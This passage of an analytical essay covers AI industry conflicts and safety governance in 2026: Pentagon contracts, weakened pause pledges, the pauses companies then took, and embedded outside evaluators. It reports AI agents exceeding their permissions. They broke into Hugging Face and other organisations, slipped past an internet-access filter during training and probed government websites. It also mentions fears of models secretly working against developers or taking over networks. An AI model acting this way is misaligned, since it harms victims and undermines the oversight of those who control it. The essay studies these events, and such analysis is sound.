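The plan probably would not have changed what the Pentagon could buy. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied it anyway. But he argues that Google could then have walked away, and that an earlier show of independence might have led to a common position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

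### Why the outcomes differed

The contract's value does little to explain why Google accepted Pentagon work in 2025 after giving up a bid in 2018. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million, and in 2018 Google had given up a chance at $10 billion. Even with a one-in-ten chance of winning, the expected revenue from that bid was $1 billion, five times as much. A small contract can lead to larger ones, and the Pentagon's AI budget had reached $13.4 billion a year, but the prospect of larger contracts also existed in 2018.

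The government's power over suppliers explains more. Baron and Diermeier's model of a campaign needs one more term to include it. Write v for what the contract is worth to the company, h for the harm that staff and customers can do if it signs, and g for the harm that the government can do if it refuses. A company that looks only to its profits turns the contract down when

h > v + g.

In 2018 Google had little reason to expect the government to punish it for refusing military work. By April 2026 it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed that estimate. If Google valued the contract at $200 million and expected government retaliation for a refusal to cost it another $2 billion, its staff and customers would have had to threaten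 $2.2 billion of damage to offset both, eleven times as much as without the government's threat. Google also faced antitrust cases and had many other government contracts to protect.

Fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. Google dropped its weapons clause a year before the threat to Anthropic, and by 2026 its managers said they were proud of military work. They may have wanted the contract anyway. Anthropic was punished and still refused, because its managers believed in the limits. It has survived so far, and raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November.

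Google had rivals during Maven too, and others carried on the project without it. The Pentagon could now replace one supplier with another more easily. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon as having accepted similar terms. This let Google argue that it was only doing what its competitors did, and it made Anthropic easier to punish. But replacing a supplier still took time. The military went on using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so developers might have had some leverage if they had refused together, though none tried.

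### Staff power and the union

Staff had also lost bargaining power. By early May, the 2026 letter had about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven petition. Laura Nolan points to layoffs, the closure of internal forums, and managers' hope that AI may replace engineers. One Google researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal.

Researchers at Google DeepMind are still hard to replace, however. Turner's plan depended on that but was never really tested, since there is no sign that Dean threatened to leave. Turner had avoided a larger coalition because he thought Google could offer some of its members $15 million each to stay, and the rest would give up.

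Resignations put less pressure on Google when they come one at a time. Liguori stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, but she left only in October, according to Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Kirsch, who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" in April, also left in October. An employee still at DeepMind warned that further departures could bring a "changing of the guard", with people who don't mind military work replacing those who do, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Hirschman had described the same danger, that an organisation's best critics leave first.

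A union might let critics stay and act together. In April, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed asking Google to recognise their union and Unite. Staff sent the request to management in May. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore the weapons clause, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

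Talks with Google DeepMind failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that settles disputes over union recognition. A union officer said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company said it had listened to staff on both sides of the question and acted in good faith (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

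*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the organisers, reports that by 1 December about 1,200 London staff were preparing to vote. It also says the company is looking at changing existing contracts to remove the lifetime ban on criticism.

Winning the vote would not give staff a say over military contracts. Google argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also describes British law as limiting unions to things like working conditions. The demand for a right to refuse projects may have the best chance, since it concerns what an employer can order a worker to do.

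The threat of a strike could matter more than the legal scope of bargaining. Liguori says that Gemini needs people to maintain it continuously, so Google could not withstand a strike, though she doesn't think one is close. In May staff were considering a milder version, "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve Gemini significantly.

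## The pledge to pause development at danger thresholds

The most demanding safety promise AI companies have made is to stop training or releasing a model if it becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic made this promise in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later adopted versions of it. By July 2026 all four had weakened it, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies have justified loosening the promise by pointing to their rivals, much as Google could defend its Pentagon contract by pointing out that its rivals had accepted similar terms. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless halted some of their work in the months after July 2026.

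### How Anthropic's pledge worked

The idea came from safety researchers. ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, was advising companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. (Scaling means making models more capable, largely by training them with more computing power.) It wanted each company to state what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) adds that outsiders should be able to check whether a company is following its policy. The British government also urged developers to adopt such policies, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* notes with approval.

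Anthropic published the first such pledge on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic 2023). It sorted models into levels loosely based on the US safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, which meant they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show an early ability to copy itself and act on its own. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to protect its weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only if leading experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If a model's abilities advanced faster than these safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

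Anthropic also had to notice the danger in time. Write D for the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, where effective compute means roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at D/6, and promised to run them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that only just avoided triggering one test would therefore face the next at

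4 × D/6 = 2D/3,

which is still a third short of the danger point. The margin was only as good as the company's estimate of D, and nobody had yet built a level 3 model.

Anthropic promised to stop training and study the model if a test triggered and the safeguards were missing. It could resume once the safeguards were in place or, if the test turned out to be too cautious, after revising the policy. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

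In a footnote on competition, Anthropic said it would ignore rivals' language models when judging how much danger its own added, because a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from Anthropic's acceptable. It allowed for substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. But Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors.

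In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers would have to solve safety problems in order to keep growing. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Meta published one in early 2025, as it and the other companies had promised in Seoul, and said it would stop developing any model that reached the framework's highest risk level.

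Supporters saw these policies as a practical alternative to calls for an immediate halt. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that people who wanted a pause had no coherent proposal, whereas a company could immediately adopt a rule tying further scaling to test results. Sceptics replied that companies could drop the rule once they feared losing to a less careful rival.

### How the companies loosened it

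In April 2025, OpenAI responded to that fear by adding a clause to its framework that says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause still reversed the principle in Anthropic's footnote, because a rival's weak safeguards could now justify a lower standard.

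In its revised framework, published that February, Google DeepMind says that whether it follows its own protocols may depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Its chief executive has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The evidence of a weakened pledge is thinnest for Meta. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies that have "weakened or voided" their pledges. But the institute calls on Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats and makes no similar recommendation for Meta.

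Anthropic retreated in stages. In 2023 it promised to define level 4, including its warning tests, before training a level 3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the detailed level 4 tests did not exist. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had defined the level 4 abilities, though not the tests. The main pledge was still in place then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

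Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safeguards for the most dangerous models are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In their place, it promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop staff from raising safety concerns.

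Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier is containing catastrophic risk, in which case it will match their precautions. Neither promise applies if even one close rival is careless. Anthropic changed the policy because it expected to be in that position, so the remaining promises cover the cases in which a pause would harm it least. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

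Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its own longer account, Anthropic adds that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, describes the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

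### Does pausing alone make the world less safe?

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives the fullest defence of the change. Holden Karnofsky helped METR to develop the original idea and has advised on the policy at Anthropic full-time since January 2025. He is also married to the company's president, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. His case and Anthropic's rest on three premises:

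1. If a careful company pauses, less careful rivals will carry on.
2. The company that pauses will lose its influence, because it will no longer have the best models to study, the staff who want to work on them, or the standing to advise governments.
3. The harm from the first two effects will be greater than the danger the pause removes.

If all three hold, pausing alone raises the total risk.

Karnofsky had defended the first premise in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He says too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would welcome a pause at Anthropic as a chance to win and to recruit. He therefore rejects the common picture in which every company would like to slow down but is afraid to go first. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his fears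 left the industry.

He may well be right about some companies, though he doesn't name them. But the premise does not get the argument very far. Write a for the risk from the company's own models that a pause removes, b for the extra risk if rivals speed up to take advantage, and c for the risk that the company's safety work would have prevented. Pausing alone makes the world less safe only if

b + c > a.

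If rivals carry on as before during a pause, they add no extra risk. Even if they speed up, a pause could still help. If it removed 3 percentage points of risk, while the rivals' extra speed and the lost safety work each added 1, total risk would fall by 1 point. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the example shows only that the conclusion depends on their size. Anthropic's best reply is that a pause removes little risk, because it delays the danger only by the few months a rival needs to build an equally dangerous model.

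The second premise depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for a few weeks keeps its staff and most of its position, but Karnofsky feared a much longer pause. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required safeguards ready except by pausing, "potentially for years", or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Few companies that depend on investors could remain frontier developers after that.

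Karnofsky also thinks that a company leading the race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has dropped out. He accepts that a pause could sometimes be a convincing signal of danger, but in February 2026 he expected it to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". A commenter on his post replied that developers help create the political mood they complain about, and that Anthropic should tell the public a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky's prediction may already be out of date, because the Democrats' victories in November and growing public concern have made safety laws more likely.

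The rest of the argument depends on the company that continues development being more careful than its rivals. Another commenter objected that a careful developer stops being careful if it keeps up with a reckless one by moving just as fast. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a related complaint about "moving goalpost" pledges. One of them, Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

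Karnofsky denies that the new policy means going ahead regardless of risk. If Anthropic justifies a risky model partly by what competitors are doing, it has to publish the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve. These steps will give critics a record to work from, but they don't oblige the company to stop. Since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make their safeguards depend on what others do, each company can cite the others as its reason for not stopping.

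### Should a company promise to pause in advance?

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic ought to pause in some circumstances, but he considers it unwise to promise to do so. He says he cannot define in advance when a pause would be right, since much depends on the political situation and on what evidence would convince outsiders. He also thinks the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk by giving staff a reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, since declaring that it had would have had drastic consequences for the company.

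This is a serious objection to any pause pledge that a company enforces on itself. It is at least as good a reason to have outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold as it is to drop the threshold.

METR's 2023 text had suggested a middle course, in which companies would include an escape clause for the case where careful developers slow down and others rush ahead. A company using it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed such a clause, and says this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because safety staff needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards standards that no one expected to meet. That is a practical reason, but an escape clause would have kept stopping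 as the default and required the company to declare it if it carried on.

Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and regrets that the original gave such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Critics think the policy did make that commitment. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others said that people had chosen careers because of the promise, though Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

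The documents support the critics' account of what Anthropic promised. The company did not break its own procedure, because it had reserved the right to revise its policy. But a reader of the 2023 text would reasonably have expected it to revise the tests and safeguards, not remove the pause.

The pledge had some effect before Anthropic withdrew it. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks seeking help with biological or chemical weapons. That work needed contributions from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common target. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The pledge worked as a deadline for building practical safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it before the company had to build any that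 were impractical.

Companies' safety frameworks now have some legal force. One commenter pointed out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have a safety framework and follow it. A company that loosens its framework therefore also loosens its legal duty. The European Union's code of practice goes further. Its signatories agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but each developer decides whether they are.

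### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, the leading developers began to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of these pauses themselves, but The Wall Street Journal reported the cancelled release.

| Date | Company | What it halted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet tighter controls | Not stated |
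| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
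| 28 September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, which it practises in simulated settings called environments. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

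OpenAI's halts in August followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The first halt is the closest the pledge has come to working as its designers intended. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, and stopped the work on Astra that lacked the stronger controls. It began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks later.

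By OpenAI's account, the immediate cause of the September pause was an agent that got past a filter on its internet access during a training run on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then most other work with its strongest models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. Anthropic's August halt came a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

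The incidents explain these pauses better than the pledges do. Anthropic had said that its capability tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone to stop. A break-in is much less ambiguous because it has a victim and a date, and a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's servers has legal and commercial reasons to stop regardless of its framework. OpenAI probably used its framework to help decide which work to stop in August, but it announced the halt less than a month after learning what its agents had done.

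### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain by an incident. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Dario Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident or to a credible concern about one. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he announced the delay in an essay two weeks after the company listed on the stock market. He called it very substantial because the leading American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months.

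Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve its protection against theft and make its models behave more reliably. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards and limited internal use of another. Smaller research projects continued, and the company had launched two new models on 9 November. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

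Anthropic delayed training until its safeguards improved, much as the 2023 policy would have required, but no pledge obliged it to. Version 3.0 required a delay only if Anthropic was well ahead or all its close rivals were careful, and Anthropic claimed neither. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than usual against its rivals, because OpenAI had lost time to its own pauses. OpenAI had paused because of its agents' behaviour rather than to match a competitor, so its pauses are weak evidence of whether it would slow down if Anthropic did.

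Public pressure probably contributed, though the only evidence is the timing. Anthropic had faced a public resignation over the risks in September, and the midterm elections had just made legislation more likely. In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself. A company that asks for compulsory delays is more convincing if it has already accepted one. Amodei's stated reason, that the safeguards weren't ready, may still be the main one, and the transfer of staff to security work supports this.

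Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, though they were recovering from a fall the week before. This is weak evidence against the premise that a company that pauses will lose its position, and it concerns a delay of six weeks, not the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if, in its own judgement, it has not made enough progress by January.

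## The 2026 push for slower development and outside evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive and more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter about slowing AI development four months before Anthropic delayed its next model. They addressed it to the US government rather than to their employers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise. But in October Anthropic had to defend itself against safety advocates who said a bill it had drafted would make dangerous models harder to stop.

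### What the letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The signatories worry most that companies may soon automate AI research. Each model could then help to build a better one faster than people can follow, which is called recursive self-improvement. They write that the world may need the option to slow development but lacks the tools to do it, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

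The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they don't say what the tools should be. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which countries accept the same limits and check on one another.

The open letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company, with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind. These are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9%, respectively, of the people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Support was probably higher among senior researchers, whom the organisers seem to have approached most. The chief scientists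 of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did several of Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI's staff were missing.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language and that he had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter, so their employees could sign without the risk that had led six of the thirteen Right to Warn signatories to stay anonymous. Meta's employees were in a different position. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

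### Why staff turned to Washington

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories answer that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once, with someone to verify that a slowdown is happening.

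Antitrust law gives them another reason to ask the government, because only the government can remove that obstacle. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned it as one of the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown. The banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had faced the same problem.

These reasons apply to a long industry-wide slowdown but are much weaker for a short one, since OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work within weeks of the letter. They also don't apply to measures that would barely weaken a company's position against its rivals. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks every leading developer spends far too little on safety and would benefit from spending more. Employees could have asked for that without involving Washington. Sinofsky's complaint is also fair when directed at the signatories who run the companies, because they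 decide how fast their own companies move.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The letter does call for an international effort, but it doesn't explain how anyone would persuade China to join. Other critics saw the letter as an attempt by the leading companies to get rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, thought that the letter played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or more than 90%, and that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. He is probably right,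 but the soft wording also makes the number of signatures weaker evidence. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Campaigners can quote the letter as evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but not that 1,200 of them want to slow down.

The government appears to have done little in response. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline can't slow AI development, and nothing public connects it to the letter.

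### The September promise

On 12 September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should begin slowing the growth of their models' abilities without halting training. One reason was that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

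Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He put them first because no company would trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone could verify it.

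Altman replied on X that he agreed about pacing, that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea, and that OpenAI would adopt them too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The two companies still had to settle what evaluators would see, whom they could talk to and what they could publish.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, published on 18 September 2026, that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying a firm to evaluate it, much as clothing brands paid factory auditors in the 1990s. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

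The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, avoids the payment problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations and public grants and takes no money from AI companies. Six of its staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six are doing.

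METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly call a cut unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published. Reuters' later account, in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open during them.

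Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Based on the LinkedIn figure from July, there is about one METR evaluator for every 930 Anthropic employees. Krell argued that the evaluators would spend most of their time reading internal documents and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and he suggested judging Anthropic by whether the number of evaluators grows as its models become more capable.

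### What OpenAI put in place

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the same week that California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control of its systems. It chose four organisations with good reputations, and gave each a different task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. Six people will work there for four months.
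- METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns.

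The table compares the promise with what the two companies have arranged.

| | The September promise | OpenAI's programme | Anthropic and METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Like an employee's | Selected models, data and records for each task | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessors; no model architecture |
| Staff | Like an employee's | Apollo and Transluce deal with pre-approved staff | Staff may share information outside the excluded categories |
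| Internal messages | Like an employee's | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system | Not spelled out |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo, one training run for METR's first task | Began in October; promised as ongoing |
| Publication | Evaluators report incidents | Reports allowed, with cuts; Transluce can't publish results on internal models | No veto; narrow cuts that METR may dispute in public |
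| Checks on the company's own safety promises | Yes | Not part of any of the four tasks | METR may report on practices |

OpenAI's restrictions on staff contact are the hardest to reconcile with Altman's promise. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week during training, for example, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If Apollo found no record and OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the findings, but not the fact itself. OpenAI may also remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

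Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

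Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the programme with a standard METR published in October, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

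OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It is right about standards, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But even without a standard, it is clear that an employee can normally read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without permission. OpenAI could have defended the programme better by comparing it with the access it had allowed before. Outside investigators had six days on site after the Hugging Face break-in, so Apollo's four months inside the company is a large improvement, even if it is not what Altman promised.

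### How the White House accord lowered the bar

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the promise and before OpenAI's programme. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither description mentions giving evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

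OpenAI linked its November programme to the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the accord, and therefore suspects OpenAI of retreating to the weaker commitment. The evidence supports him. OpenAI can say that it has kept its word to the White House, which makes it easier to leave the stronger promise unmentioned. However, the accord extended the idea of outside assessment to four companies besides the two that had made the September promise, and a joint pledge can bring in companies that would not have acted alone.

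### Anthropic's draft bill

The day after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Politico published details of the federal AI bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the story. The bill would have required large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have reviewed each developer regularly and had 72 hours to report an imminent danger. None of the companies' voluntary pledges is enforceable, so these duties would have been an improvement.

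Critics objected mainly to the clauses that made a model hard to stop and took powers from the states. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable danger, in the near future, of causing more than $1 billion in harm or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would still have had to go to a federal court, and no other federal agency could have suspended a model.

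Amodei's warning shows how high this bar was. In September he thought that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to do enormous damage. A judge could easily decide that a danger six months away was not imminent, and by then the model might be in wide use.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He wrote that it would arguably make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it already was. This is plausible, because over the summer the Trump administration had used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. Under the draft, the government would probably have had to go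 to court to do this. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that change, but Wiblin acknowledged that it also had reason to distrust the administration.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's leaked draft AI safety bill as "sensible policies" that Anthropic had been promoting openly since June. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

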